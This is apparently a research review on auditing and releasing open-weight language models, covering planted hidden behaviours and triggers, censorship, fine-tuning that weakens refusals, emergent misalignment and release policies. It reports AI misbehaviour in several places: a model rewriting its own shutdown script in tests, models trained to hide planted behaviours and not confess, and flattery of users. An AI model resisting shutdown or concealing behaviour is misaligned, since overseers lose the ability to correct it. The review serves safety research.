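The lack of a match is also weak evidence, because OLMoTrace misses paraphrases and translations. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, where each new name breaks the match. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source far lower than the paper's own method did.

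Godey and colleagues used the same kind of index to look for leaked test questions. They found 24% of MMLU's questions word for word in OLMo 2's training data, compared with 1% for the first OLMo. OLMo 2 7B scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the rest. The leak may not be the cause, because EuroLLM 9B and Mistral 7B also scored higher on the matched questions, by 6.4 and 5.4 points, although neither trained on OLMo 2's data. The same questions may have leaked into those models' training data too, or they may be easier.

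### Testing the auditors

If an audit finds nothing, either the model has no hidden behaviour or the auditor missed it. Researchers measure how often auditors miss hidden behaviours by planting one in a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right:

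| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper sets up many conversations in which the model writes the user's turn | 53.2% |
| A helper writes many openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Records of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Making the model write the user's turn can reveal what kind of conversation it was trained on. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent rarely found it through ordinary chat. When the agent had a model trained on example conversations write the user's turn, the model produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs.

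Tools that read or change activations helped only with the easiest group of models, those that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The tools raised the average success rate on this group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger training. The success rate was 91% in Minder and colleagues' experiment, but their agent could compare each model with the version before tuning. Also, half of the example conversations in AuditBench were ordinary, and mixing in ordinary text weakened the traces in the earlier study.

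Some tools produced evidence that the agent failed to use. In two thirds of the runs where the agent had a tool for making the model continue raw text, it never used that tool. Honesty steering made models claim faults they didn't have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

The success rates are generous, because the agent succeeds if any one of its ten guesses is right. They also don't measure how often the agent would flag a harmless model. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that develop during ordinary training.

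### What Gaperon's makers planted

The French-English models in Gaperon offer a test closer to that situation, because Godey and colleagues planted harmless behaviours during pretraining. They trained the models to switch from English to French after one sequence of three Latin words, and to German after another. They put each sequence in 25,600 samples scattered through the training data, and the models trained on each sample only once. The French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 99.3% in the 24-billion one, and the German trigger worked almost as often.

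Ordinary prompting would rarely find these triggers. If the three words came from a list of 10,000, there would be a trillion possible sequences. An auditor with the training data could search for English documents that suddenly change language. Researchers who want to test other methods can withhold the data from auditors and later use it to check the auditors' findings. The team also added 130 invented facts for studying how models memorise information.

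For a version called Garlic, the team deliberately trained on benchmark test sets. The table compares it with Pepper, which trained on some benchmarks' training questions but not deliberately on their test questions:

| 24B model | Average of nine tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper | 65.9 | 52.2 |
| Garlic | 81.1 | 79.8 |

Researchers can use these models to check whether contamination tests work, including the sentence-completion test used on Qwen. Pepper is an imperfect control because the team didn't remove leaked test questions from the web data.

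Garlic also shows a weakness in a common check, in which auditors test a suspect model on a new benchmark to see whether its advantage disappears. On CareQA, a medical test the team had not added to the training data, the 8B Pepper model scored 39.4 and the Garlic versions scored about 55. An auditor relying on that benchmark would have seen a real improvement and might have cleared the model.

### Political censorship in the weights and in the service

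For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of the time and the Western ones 0% to 3%, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. These differences shrank for less sensitive questions, so a general difference in quality can't fully explain them.

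To find out whether a refusal comes from the weights, an auditor can send the same questions to the hosted service and to a local copy of the same model version, with no system message. If the local copy refuses too, the weights are enough to produce the refusal. If only the service refuses, the likely cause is a filter or a hidden instruction.

Studies of DeepSeek's R1 show how easily this comparison can mislead. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) sent 646 sensitive topics to R1 through DeepSeek's official service, and only 12 produced an error or an empty reply. Earlier researchers had found far more censorship in Qwen models distilled from R1. The paper suggests that the official service may filter less strictly, but the two studies used different weights, so the difference may come from the weights instead.

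Counting only errors and empty replies also misses evasive answers, which *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) calls soft censorship. On sensitive topics, R1's written reasoning often differed from its final answer.

*R1dacted* (2025) gives better evidence that at least some of the censorship is in the weights. It collected more than 10,000 prompts that R1 censors, and found that the behaviour can pass to models distilled from R1, though imperfectly. A filter on DeepSeek's servers wouldn't affect a distilled model running on someone else's computer. A simple change to the prompt got around most of the censorship, so R1 still had much of the censored information.

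Jiralerspong and Bricken's experiment is more direct because they changed Qwen3-8B's refusal behaviour by altering its activations, without using a hosted service. They found a similar feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek made this model by training Qwen3-8B's base model on R1's answers, so the feature could have come from either company's training and isn't independent confirmation.

A model can also pick up political bias from web text without any decision by the developer. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a study in *Nature*, compared China's state-coordinated media with CulturaX, a public training dataset built from web pages. It identified more than three million Chinese-language documents there, according to Fortune (2026). It also found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese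 than in English. These findings are a good reason to repeat an audit of political bias in several languages, but they don't show that the Chinese government deliberately manipulated American developers, or that the documents in CulturaX caused the difference in any particular commercial model.

### Undeclared ancestry

A developer may release a derived model without naming its parent, perhaps to avoid the parent's licence. A model's ancestry also matters for safety, because a derived model may inherit a backdoor, and a model trained on another model's output can acquire that model's traits.

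Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, detect relationships by comparing answers. They gave 305 models the same 600 prompts, 100 from each of six benchmarks. A separate program turned each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, so that "holiday" and "vacation" count as similar. The squared distance between models A and B is

d² = Σ ‖aⱼ − bⱼ‖²

where aⱼ and bⱼ are the vectors for their answers to prompt j. To make comparison cheaper, the team joined each model's 600 vectors into one and multiplied it by a fixed random matrix. This gives a much shorter vector, the model's "DNA", and roughly preserves the distances. Halving the permitted distortion requires about four times as many numbers.

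The method needs only text, so it works on hosted models and across different architectures and tokenizers. Wu and colleagues report that it matches or outperforms earlier methods and that it revealed previously undocumented relationships.

The accuracy of the measured distance depends partly on the sample of prompts. With 600 random prompts, the paper's formula gives at most a 10% chance that the average squared distance is off by more than 5% of its maximum, and at most about a 1 in 80,000 chance that it is off by more than 10% of its maximum. These bounds don't include the error added by the random matrix. They also don't give the probability that one model was derived from another, since training on the same public data or learning from the same teacher can also make two models' answers similar.

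False alarms are a bigger problem when an auditor searches a large collection. The 305 models form 46,360 pairs, so a test that wrongly flagged only 1% of unrelated pairs would produce more than 400 false alarms. A close match in answers is a good reason to investigate further. If the suspected parent and child have the same architecture and both sets of weights are public, the auditor can compare their parameters. Models trained separately from different random starting points shouldn't have closely matching parameters, so a strong parameter match is much better evidence of derivation than similar answers.

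## Deciding whether to release the weights

A company that finds a problem in a hosted model can fix it for every user at once. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released four months later, because it doesn't control other people's copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these two cases to explain why releasing weights is a different kind of decision from launching a service.

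### What the developer gives up

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't delete the copies that other people have made or see how they use them on their own computers. The operator of a hosted service, by contrast, can check who its customers are, look for signs of misuse and close accounts.

The filters on a hosted service don't come with the weights either, and a model can behave much worse without them. In November 2026 the safety organisation Concordia AI published tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro that DeepSeek had commissioned. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the service's filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

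The refusals a model has learned are released with its weights, but other people can train them away, sometimes by accident. A licence that forbids harmful uses is also hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow:

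marginal risk = expected harm with the weights public − expected harm without them

Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some kind of attack, and 2% of them, or 20, succeed with the help of search engines and existing open models. If a new model would raise the success rate to 3%, there would be 30 successful attacks, so the model's marginal risk is 10 successful attacks a year. If the model also led another 500 people to try, there would be 45 successful attacks and the marginal risk would be 25. A developer therefore has to consider how many more people would attempt an attack because of the model, as well as how much it would help each attacker.

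The estimated added risk of releasing a model's weights depends on the baseline. Closed models are a poor baseline on their own, because the companies that host them can block requests and ban users. An open model can be weaker than a closed one and still add risk if it gives help that the closed model's filters would block.

Small marginal risks can also add up. If each new model is 5% better at a dangerous task than the best open model before it, no single release changes much, but after ten releases the best open model is 63% better than the one at the start. A developer can guard against this by also comparing its model with a fixed standard, such as a level of ability it decided in advance was too dangerous to release.

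### The assessment in order

1. List the possible harms. The usual ones are hacking and chemical and biological weapons, but a chat model can also harm its own users, for example by encouraging an eating disorder.
2. Choose the baseline for each harm, normally the strongest open-weight model in that area together with ordinary tools such as web search. A model that is mediocre overall may be the strongest in one area.
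3. Test what people will actually have. That means the final checkpoint without filters, with the tools people are likely to give it, and after further training by someone who wants the dangerous ability.
4. Estimate the marginal risk from the results. Here the developer has to judge who could do something that they couldn't do before, how likely they are to do it, how bad it would be and how uncertain all of this is.
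5. Identify the safeguards that will still work after release, and test the model again with them.
6. Compare the remaining risk with the benefits of release, and with the benefits of more limited access.
7. Publish the decision with its reasons, and keep watching for misuse. Reports of misuse can't bring the model back, but they can change the next decision.

Developers should choose the baseline before running the tests, because afterwards they can pick one that makes the model look harmless. The fourth step is the least reliable, because a model that answers exam questions about viruses may be of little use in a laboratory, and a model that fails a test may succeed a year later with better tools.

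### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI carried out the third step before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how a team trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the resulting model with open and closed models.

The specially trained gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High" in both areas on its own scale of dangerous capability. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

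The study is a better guide to risk than a test of the ordinary chat model, because it allows for what a determined user might do. But "worst case" means the worst that OpenAI's team achieved in 2025. Other people may find better training methods or connect the model to better tools, and OpenAI can't withdraw the weights if they do. The conclusion also depends on where OpenAI sets the threshold for "High", and it doesn't cover harms outside the two areas.

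Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Thinking Machines Lab has since done a similar study for its model Inkling.

### Safeguards that can outlast release

Casper and colleagues divide the technical safeguards for open weights into five families. They also read the documentation of ten popular language models from 2025 and noted which safeguards it mentions:

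| Family | What the developer does | Main weakness | Models that report it (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data curation | Keeps dangerous material out of training | The model may look up or work out what is missing | 6 |
| Tamper-resistant training | Makes dangerous abilities hard to restore | Enough further training defeats it | 0 |
| Tampering evaluations | Measures how dangerous a modified copy could become | No test covers every possible change | 1 |
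| Staged deployment | Widens access step by step | It delays the benefits, and protects only until full release | 0 |
| Provenance and monitoring | Traces copies and derived models | It reveals misuse but doesn't stop it | 0 |

Only OpenAI reported testing for modification, which is striking because safety researchers consider it the main threat to open-weight safeguards. Developers may, however, use safeguards without reporting them.

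Tamper-resistant training includes unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model. In tests by other researchers, even the best of these defences tend to fail after several hundred steps of training meant to undo them, and the ones that last longer usually damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Some researchers have instead tried training models on false information about dangerous procedures. So far, the models don't reliably apply this information in new situations, and the training can affect their answers on other topics.

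Staged deployment usually means giving a few people access first, but there are technical versions too. A developer can split a model so that some layers run on the user's computer and the rest on its own server. The two computers must exchange data for every token, which is slow, and it isn't clear how easily a user could reconstruct the layers on the server. Encrypting the weights so that nobody can run them without the developer is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far too few for a good chat model.

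After release, developers can look for watermarks, which are signals hidden in a model's weights or behaviour. Ordinary changes such as compression, merging and fine-tuning can erase them. Ancestry tests need no watermark, but testing every pair of models on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and most methods can't handle a model with several parents. Before release, a developer could use proof of training, like OPEN-1B's, to show that it left out a dangerous dataset.

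### Removing dangerous texts before training

Models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, and that knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. This is the main argument for removing dangerous texts from the training data before pretraining.

The best evidence for filtering pretraining data is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study led by Kyle O'Brien, who also co-wrote Casper and colleagues' review. The team removed texts related to biological threats and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on what remained. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and withstood thousands of steps of further training, whereas defences added after pretraining usually survive several hundred.

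This shows that a developer can keep specialised knowledge out of a small model, and that the effect is fairly durable. It doesn't show that the model is safe when a user can supply the missing information, because the model could still answer questions about a relevant textbook or paper when the team put one in the prompt. Human experts are better than novices at finding and using such documents, so a model without the specialised knowledge may also be worse at it, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test with large models.

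The filter also removed many harmless documents, and larger models may need stricter filtering because they learn more from each example. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the study. A safeguard that survives thousands of training steps may still not deter anyone with suitable data, since that much training can be cheap.

Results for other models and topics are mixed. OpenAI found that one kind of filtering didn't work for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues think that removing a whole field of science can work well, but that filtering does much less against toxic language or very narrow scientific topics. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so it's hard to tell why one attempt worked and another failed.

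Hacking is harder to separate from useful skills than biological weapons are, because someone who can find and fix a bug has most of what they need to exploit it. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Constantin reports the effect on a hacking test:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro before the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro after the removal | 81% |

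Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But it undid only about a sixth of the improvement over the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, and the released model still scores almost two and a half times as high. The rest of the improvement probably comes from better general skill at coding and using tools. On this test, the release therefore made Moonshot's open models much better at hacking, despite the safeguard.

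The experiment also didn't test filtering before pretraining. Moonshot AI kept K3's base, so whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining was probably still there. The scores show that a developer can reduce a dangerous skill somewhat and still have a competitive model, but they don't show how much of the lost ability someone could restore. Alibaba and Tencent have announced similar measures, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

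### How far open models trail in hacking

If open models always reach a dangerous ability some months after closed ones, defenders can use the closed models in the meantime to find and fix weaknesses. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated this lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

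The institute used two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. The other is a set of simulated company networks that the model has to attack without help. The main one has 32 steps, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. These are the closed models that two open ones matched:

| Test | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
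|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

The estimate of 4 to 7 months is for the best open model, GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro is further behind on the simulated attack. The lag on short tasks is better supported, because it rests on many more tests, and the American institute CAISI also found GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6.

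The simulated networks have no defenders who respond to an attack, so success in them is easier than in a well-protected company. However, UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. At advertised prices, a long attack run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek, the weaker model, for the price of one with Opus.

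The lag between open and closed models describes past progress, and UK AISI doesn't claim to know how soon open models will match the unusually large advances that two closed models made in April 2026. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3, released in July, reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, once someone had directed it and given it access to the network.

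### Two developers' release rules

In July 2026, after releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines published its approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company asks whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it, meaning whether organisations can patch their systems and catch attacks. Its rule is to choose the most open form of access that the evidence supports, then use what it learns to decide on the next step.

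DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. 观察者网 noticed that the document was gone from DeepSeek's website the next day, so it's unclear whether it is the final version. The fullest account is 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. DeepSeek gives each model a level in each of four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

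| Level | Position in that area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | A comparison with DeepSeek's red lines, safeguards, tests without filters, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | No release unless the comparison shows a documented safety margin |

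In practice the two rules differ like this:

| | Thinking Machines | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Existing open-weight models | The best open-weight models and the frontier |
| Worst-case test | After further training | Without the service's filters |
| Outside testers | Four organisations tested Inkling | The model card summarises any outside results |
| Readiness of defenders | Part of the decision | Benefits to defenders count, but there is no separate test |
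| Fixed limit | None | Red lines, but no published numbers |

DeepSeek's rule is more definite. It specifies when the company will withhold weights, requires separate decisions for the hosted service and the weights, and assigns model testing and release management to different people. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the committee must approve the release of weights at L2 and above. The committee has at least seven members, from teams including management, product and safety, so some have a commercial interest in the decision.

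A model's level can drop without the model becoming less dangerous, because the levels depend on comparisons with other open and closed models. A model at L2 drops to L1 when a rival releases a stronger open model, and a model at L3 can drop to L2 when closed models improve. The red lines are supposed to provide a fixed limit, but DeepSeek requires a comparison with them only at L2 and L3. DeepSeek does record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. This could reveal the problem, but the committee would still have to act on it.

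Thinking Machines has a broader view of marginal risk. It asks whether a model advances the most dangerous abilities, and also whether it makes existing abilities easier to use, for instance because it accepts images and sound or is easy to adapt. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. This was a fairly easy case, because Inkling wasn't at the frontier. The company hasn't stated a limit, so outsiders can't predict what it would do with a frontier model.

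Both rules are voluntary and leave the developer to judge its own model. They are still an improvement on releasing a model without any safety testing, as DeepSeek apparently did with V3.2 in December 2025, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. European law already requires developers of the largest models to assess systemic risks, whether or not they release the weights.

### The case for release

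Open weights let anyone check a model. Researchers could study censorship in DeepSeek's R1 without asking DeepSeek for permission, and independent safety researchers had a model close to the frontier to work on. A developer could instead give selected researchers the same access without publishing the weights. That would be enough for many studies, but the developer would choose who examines its model, and researchers who depend on its goodwill may hesitate to publish unfavorable results. With open weights, if independent checks find a problem after release, the developer can't fix the copies already in circulation.

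Defenders also benefit, because they can run an open model inside their own network without sending confidential records to another company, and nobody can withdraw it during an emergency. Hugging Face used open-weight models when it fought off an attack, according to The Decoder. But attackers get the same model at the same time, and they need only one unfixed weakness, while fixing them all can take defenders months. Thinking Machines treats the net effect on security as uncertain, which seems right. That uncertainty is a good argument for letting defenders use a model first.

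Open weights also spread power. If only a few companies can train and alter strong models, everyone else has to accept their prices, rules and political assumptions. The best objection is that publishing the weights also gives power to criminals and hostile governments, and may not give much to ordinary people, who still depend on hosting companies for the largest models. Those companies do at least have to compete on price.

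Releasing the weights gives researchers a fixed model that they can inspect and alter. Most research of this kind doesn't need the strongest model, so delaying that model's release by a few months would do little harm to science. The exception is research into behaviours that appear only in the most capable models, including some of the behaviours that safety researchers worry about most.

### The case for restriction

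The main argument for withholding weights is that a mistaken release can't be undone. Özcan and colleagues point out that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far isn't evidence of safety, because models' abilities are growing fast and nobody systematically tracks when they cross a dangerous threshold. By the time there is clear evidence of harm, the weights will have been widely copied. Alone, this argument would justify withholding every model, since nobody can prove that a model is harmless. It becomes useful when combined with marginal risk, because the first open model with a new dangerous ability deserves far more caution than the tenth.

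Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, and the original developers have no way to stop this. Supporters of release can reply that people misuse closed models too, and that a company can detect this only by monitoring all its customers. Such monitoring does reduce customers' privacy, but a company that keeps its model closed can close an abuser's account, which a company that has released the weights can't do.

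There is also a dispute about national security. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) argues that advanced Chinese AI, including models with open weights, is a serious and growing threat to the United States, because the Chinese Communist Party treats it as a means of political control and economic dominance. Even if it is, that doesn't mean American developers should withhold their own weights, since people who want open models would then be left with mainly Chinese ones. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) observes that Chinese releases have continued despite years of speculation that Beijing would stop them.

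Holding a model back gives defenders time, even if a rival will soon release something as good. If the rival needs six months, defenders gain six months. Developers sometimes argue that restraint is pointless because a rival will release a similar model anyway. Özcan and colleagues accept that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. But if every developer makes the same excuse, nobody will ever hold a model back, so restraint works much better with common standards than as a decision by one company.

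The case for release is strong for most models, because they are clearly weaker than existing open ones in every dangerous area, but it is weak for a model that would be the first of its kind to give many people a seriously dangerous ability. Casper and colleagues add that some models could pose major risks however their developers deploy them, so keeping the weights private isn't enough to make those models safe.

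### Staged and vetted access

Much of the debate treats release as a yes-or-no question, but a developer can widen access in stages:

1. It offers the model as a monitored service.
2. It lets customers fine-tune the model on its servers, where it can see what they are training it to do.
3. It gives vetted defenders and researchers access with fewer filters, or with the model's internals.
4. It publishes the weights.

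At each stage of a release, the developer learns how people use the model, and defenders have time to prepare. The developer should decide beforehand what evidence would stop the next stage, because commercial pressure grows once it has announced a date. A model can also become safer to release without changing, for example after companies have patched the weaknesses it can find.

A staged release helps only if each stage lasts long enough. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Eleven days may be enough for government testers to measure a model's skills, but not for hospitals or small companies to fix what those testers find. Waiting too long is also a problem, because defenders who practise on an old model learn little about current attacks.

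Vetting researchers works best when the developer keeps the weights. Meta let approved researchers download the first LLaMA, and within about a week someone had posted the files publicly. If researchers need to study the internals of a model that isn't ready for release, the developer can let them run experiments on its own computers, though the developer will then know what they are looking for.

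## Using and modifying open models in research

Researchers who fine-tune a chat model and publish the weights usually test it far less than a company would before releasing a model. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a little more training makes a chat model better at following everyday instructions. They download Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, train it on 1,600 harmless examples from Alpaca's data, find an improvement and publish the new weights. Several things can go wrong in this process without affecting the instruction-following score.

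### Checking the files and licences

Anyone can upload an altered copy of a popular model under a similar name. Casper and colleagues warn that open-weight models often pass between many people, any of whom can add a harmful behaviour such as a backdoor. Researchers should download the model from the developer's own account, record the revision and compare each file's hash with the published one. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the developer uploaded, though not that it is harmless.

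Some model files can run code. Older PyTorch checkpoints use Python's pickle format, which can execute commands as soon as someone loads the file. The safetensors format is safer because it stores only arrays of numbers and a short description of them. Some models also need custom code from their download page. Researchers should read that code before running it, or run it on an isolated machine that holds no passwords. The chat template is a small program too, and an altered one could add a hidden instruction to every conversation. Printing the full text that the model receives would reveal the added instruction.

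The model and the training data have separate licences. Llama 3.1's licence allows fine-tuning, but anyone who distributes the result must include the licence, display "Built with Llama" and start the model's name with "Llama". Alpaca's data is for non-commercial use only. Someone who may want to sell the model later could start from Qwen3-8B, whose Apache licence mainly requires them to keep the notices and say what they changed. They could train it on Dolly, a set of instructions and answers that was written by employees of the company Databricks and can be used commercially. It is best to settle the licensing before training, because changing the dataset means training again.

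### Harmless data can weaken refusals

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary data can make it more willing to answer harmful requests. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured this in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. They used three sets of general or coding instructions and two sets of exam-style questions, one in maths and one in medicine. Most runs used LoRA for 200 steps on 1,600 examples, with three seeds each. The table shows the share of 288 harmful requests that five of the models complied with:

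| Model | Before tuning | After general or coding instructions | After maths or medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11.1–21.9% | 0.3–2.8% |

The researcher in the example has chosen one of the worst combinations. Alpaca's data raised compliance by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven dense models. Training all the parameters raised it further, and Llama 3.1 8B complied with 54% to 84% of the requests after being tuned this way on instructions.

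Exam-style data can also weaken a model's safety. The GSM8K maths questions raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo 2 13B. They had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B in these experiments, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened the same model's safety. The difference must come from the training settings or the safety tests, so a dataset's effect can't be judged from its subject alone.

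The outcome also depends on the random seed. With the same model and data, the highest and lowest results from the three seeds typically differed by 5 points, and in one case by 26.

To find out what changes inside the models, Cao and colleagues trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied them unchanged to the tuned versions. At the last token of the user's request, the probes separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly in all 138 tuned models, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987. At the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins, the separation shrank to a median of 38% of its original value in models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the others.

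The tuned models therefore still carry the information that a request is harmful, but that information has less effect on how the answer starts. The evidence is only correlational, since the team didn't change the activations to see whether refusals came back. The probes can still rank several tuned versions of one model without generating any answers, but they can't replace testing the answers, because different models with the same level of separation refuse at different rates. The probes were also less accurate on requests from other sources.

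### Narrow training can change behaviour broadly

Emergent misalignment is a different side effect, in which narrow training makes a model give harmful answers to innocent questions on other subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws and did not warn the user about them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The rate for fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

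Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. The flaws alone therefore can't be the cause, and the team suspects that the apparent intent behind the answers matters. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused harmful requests, so a refusal test can miss emergent misalignment. Models trained to comply with harmful requests, by contrast, didn't become broadly misaligned.

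Ordinary questions can miss misalignment in a fine-tuned model. Asking models to answer in a code format like that of their training data raised the rate of misaligned answers and revealed misalignment in some models that had seemed unaffected. Researchers should test a fine-tuned model both in ordinary conversation and in the format of its training data.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets chosen to produce the effect. They measured eight behaviours, such as deception and discrimination, before and after tuning, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, the score is the increase as a share of the largest increase possible:

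Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If the rate rises from 10% to 28%, Δ is 0.18 / 0.9 = 0.2. These are the averages over all behaviours and datasets, with the change in ability on three ordinary benchmarks:

| Model | Average Δ | Change in ability, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
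| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since a model with less knowledge gives more false answers. Qwen3.8-27B's near-zero score may be due to its unusual design, because LoRA changed the attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. The team trained each combination only once and used judge models for scoring, so small differences between models mean little.

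As a control for 12 of the 13 datasets, the team also trained each model on the same prompts with well-behaved answers, and misalignment barely rose. But other researchers have caused misalignment with examples that look harmless individually, and bad medical or financial advice is enough to cause it. Checking that the answers in a dataset are correct therefore helps with safety as well as quality.

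Many studies measure emergent misalignment with only the eight questions that Betley's team used, but a low score on such a short test is weak evidence that a model's behaviour hasn't changed. After training on insecure code, the eight models scored an average of 0 on those questions, although their discrimination score changed by an average of 0.18. When two tuned models had identical scores on the eight questions, they typically differed by 0.28 on at least one behaviour.

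Two 2026 papers suggest that tuning causes emergent misalignment by strengthening something already in the model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that a model's activations before tuning partly predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, blocking a small set of directions in the activations throughout training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0, while blocking random directions left it at 27.5%. This second result might lead to a remedy, but researchers would first have to find the right directions.

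### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Alpaca was trained on answers from another model, and such data can pass on traits that don't appear in its visible content. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only correctly formatted numbers and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. Training on numbers from a model without the owl instruction had no such effect.

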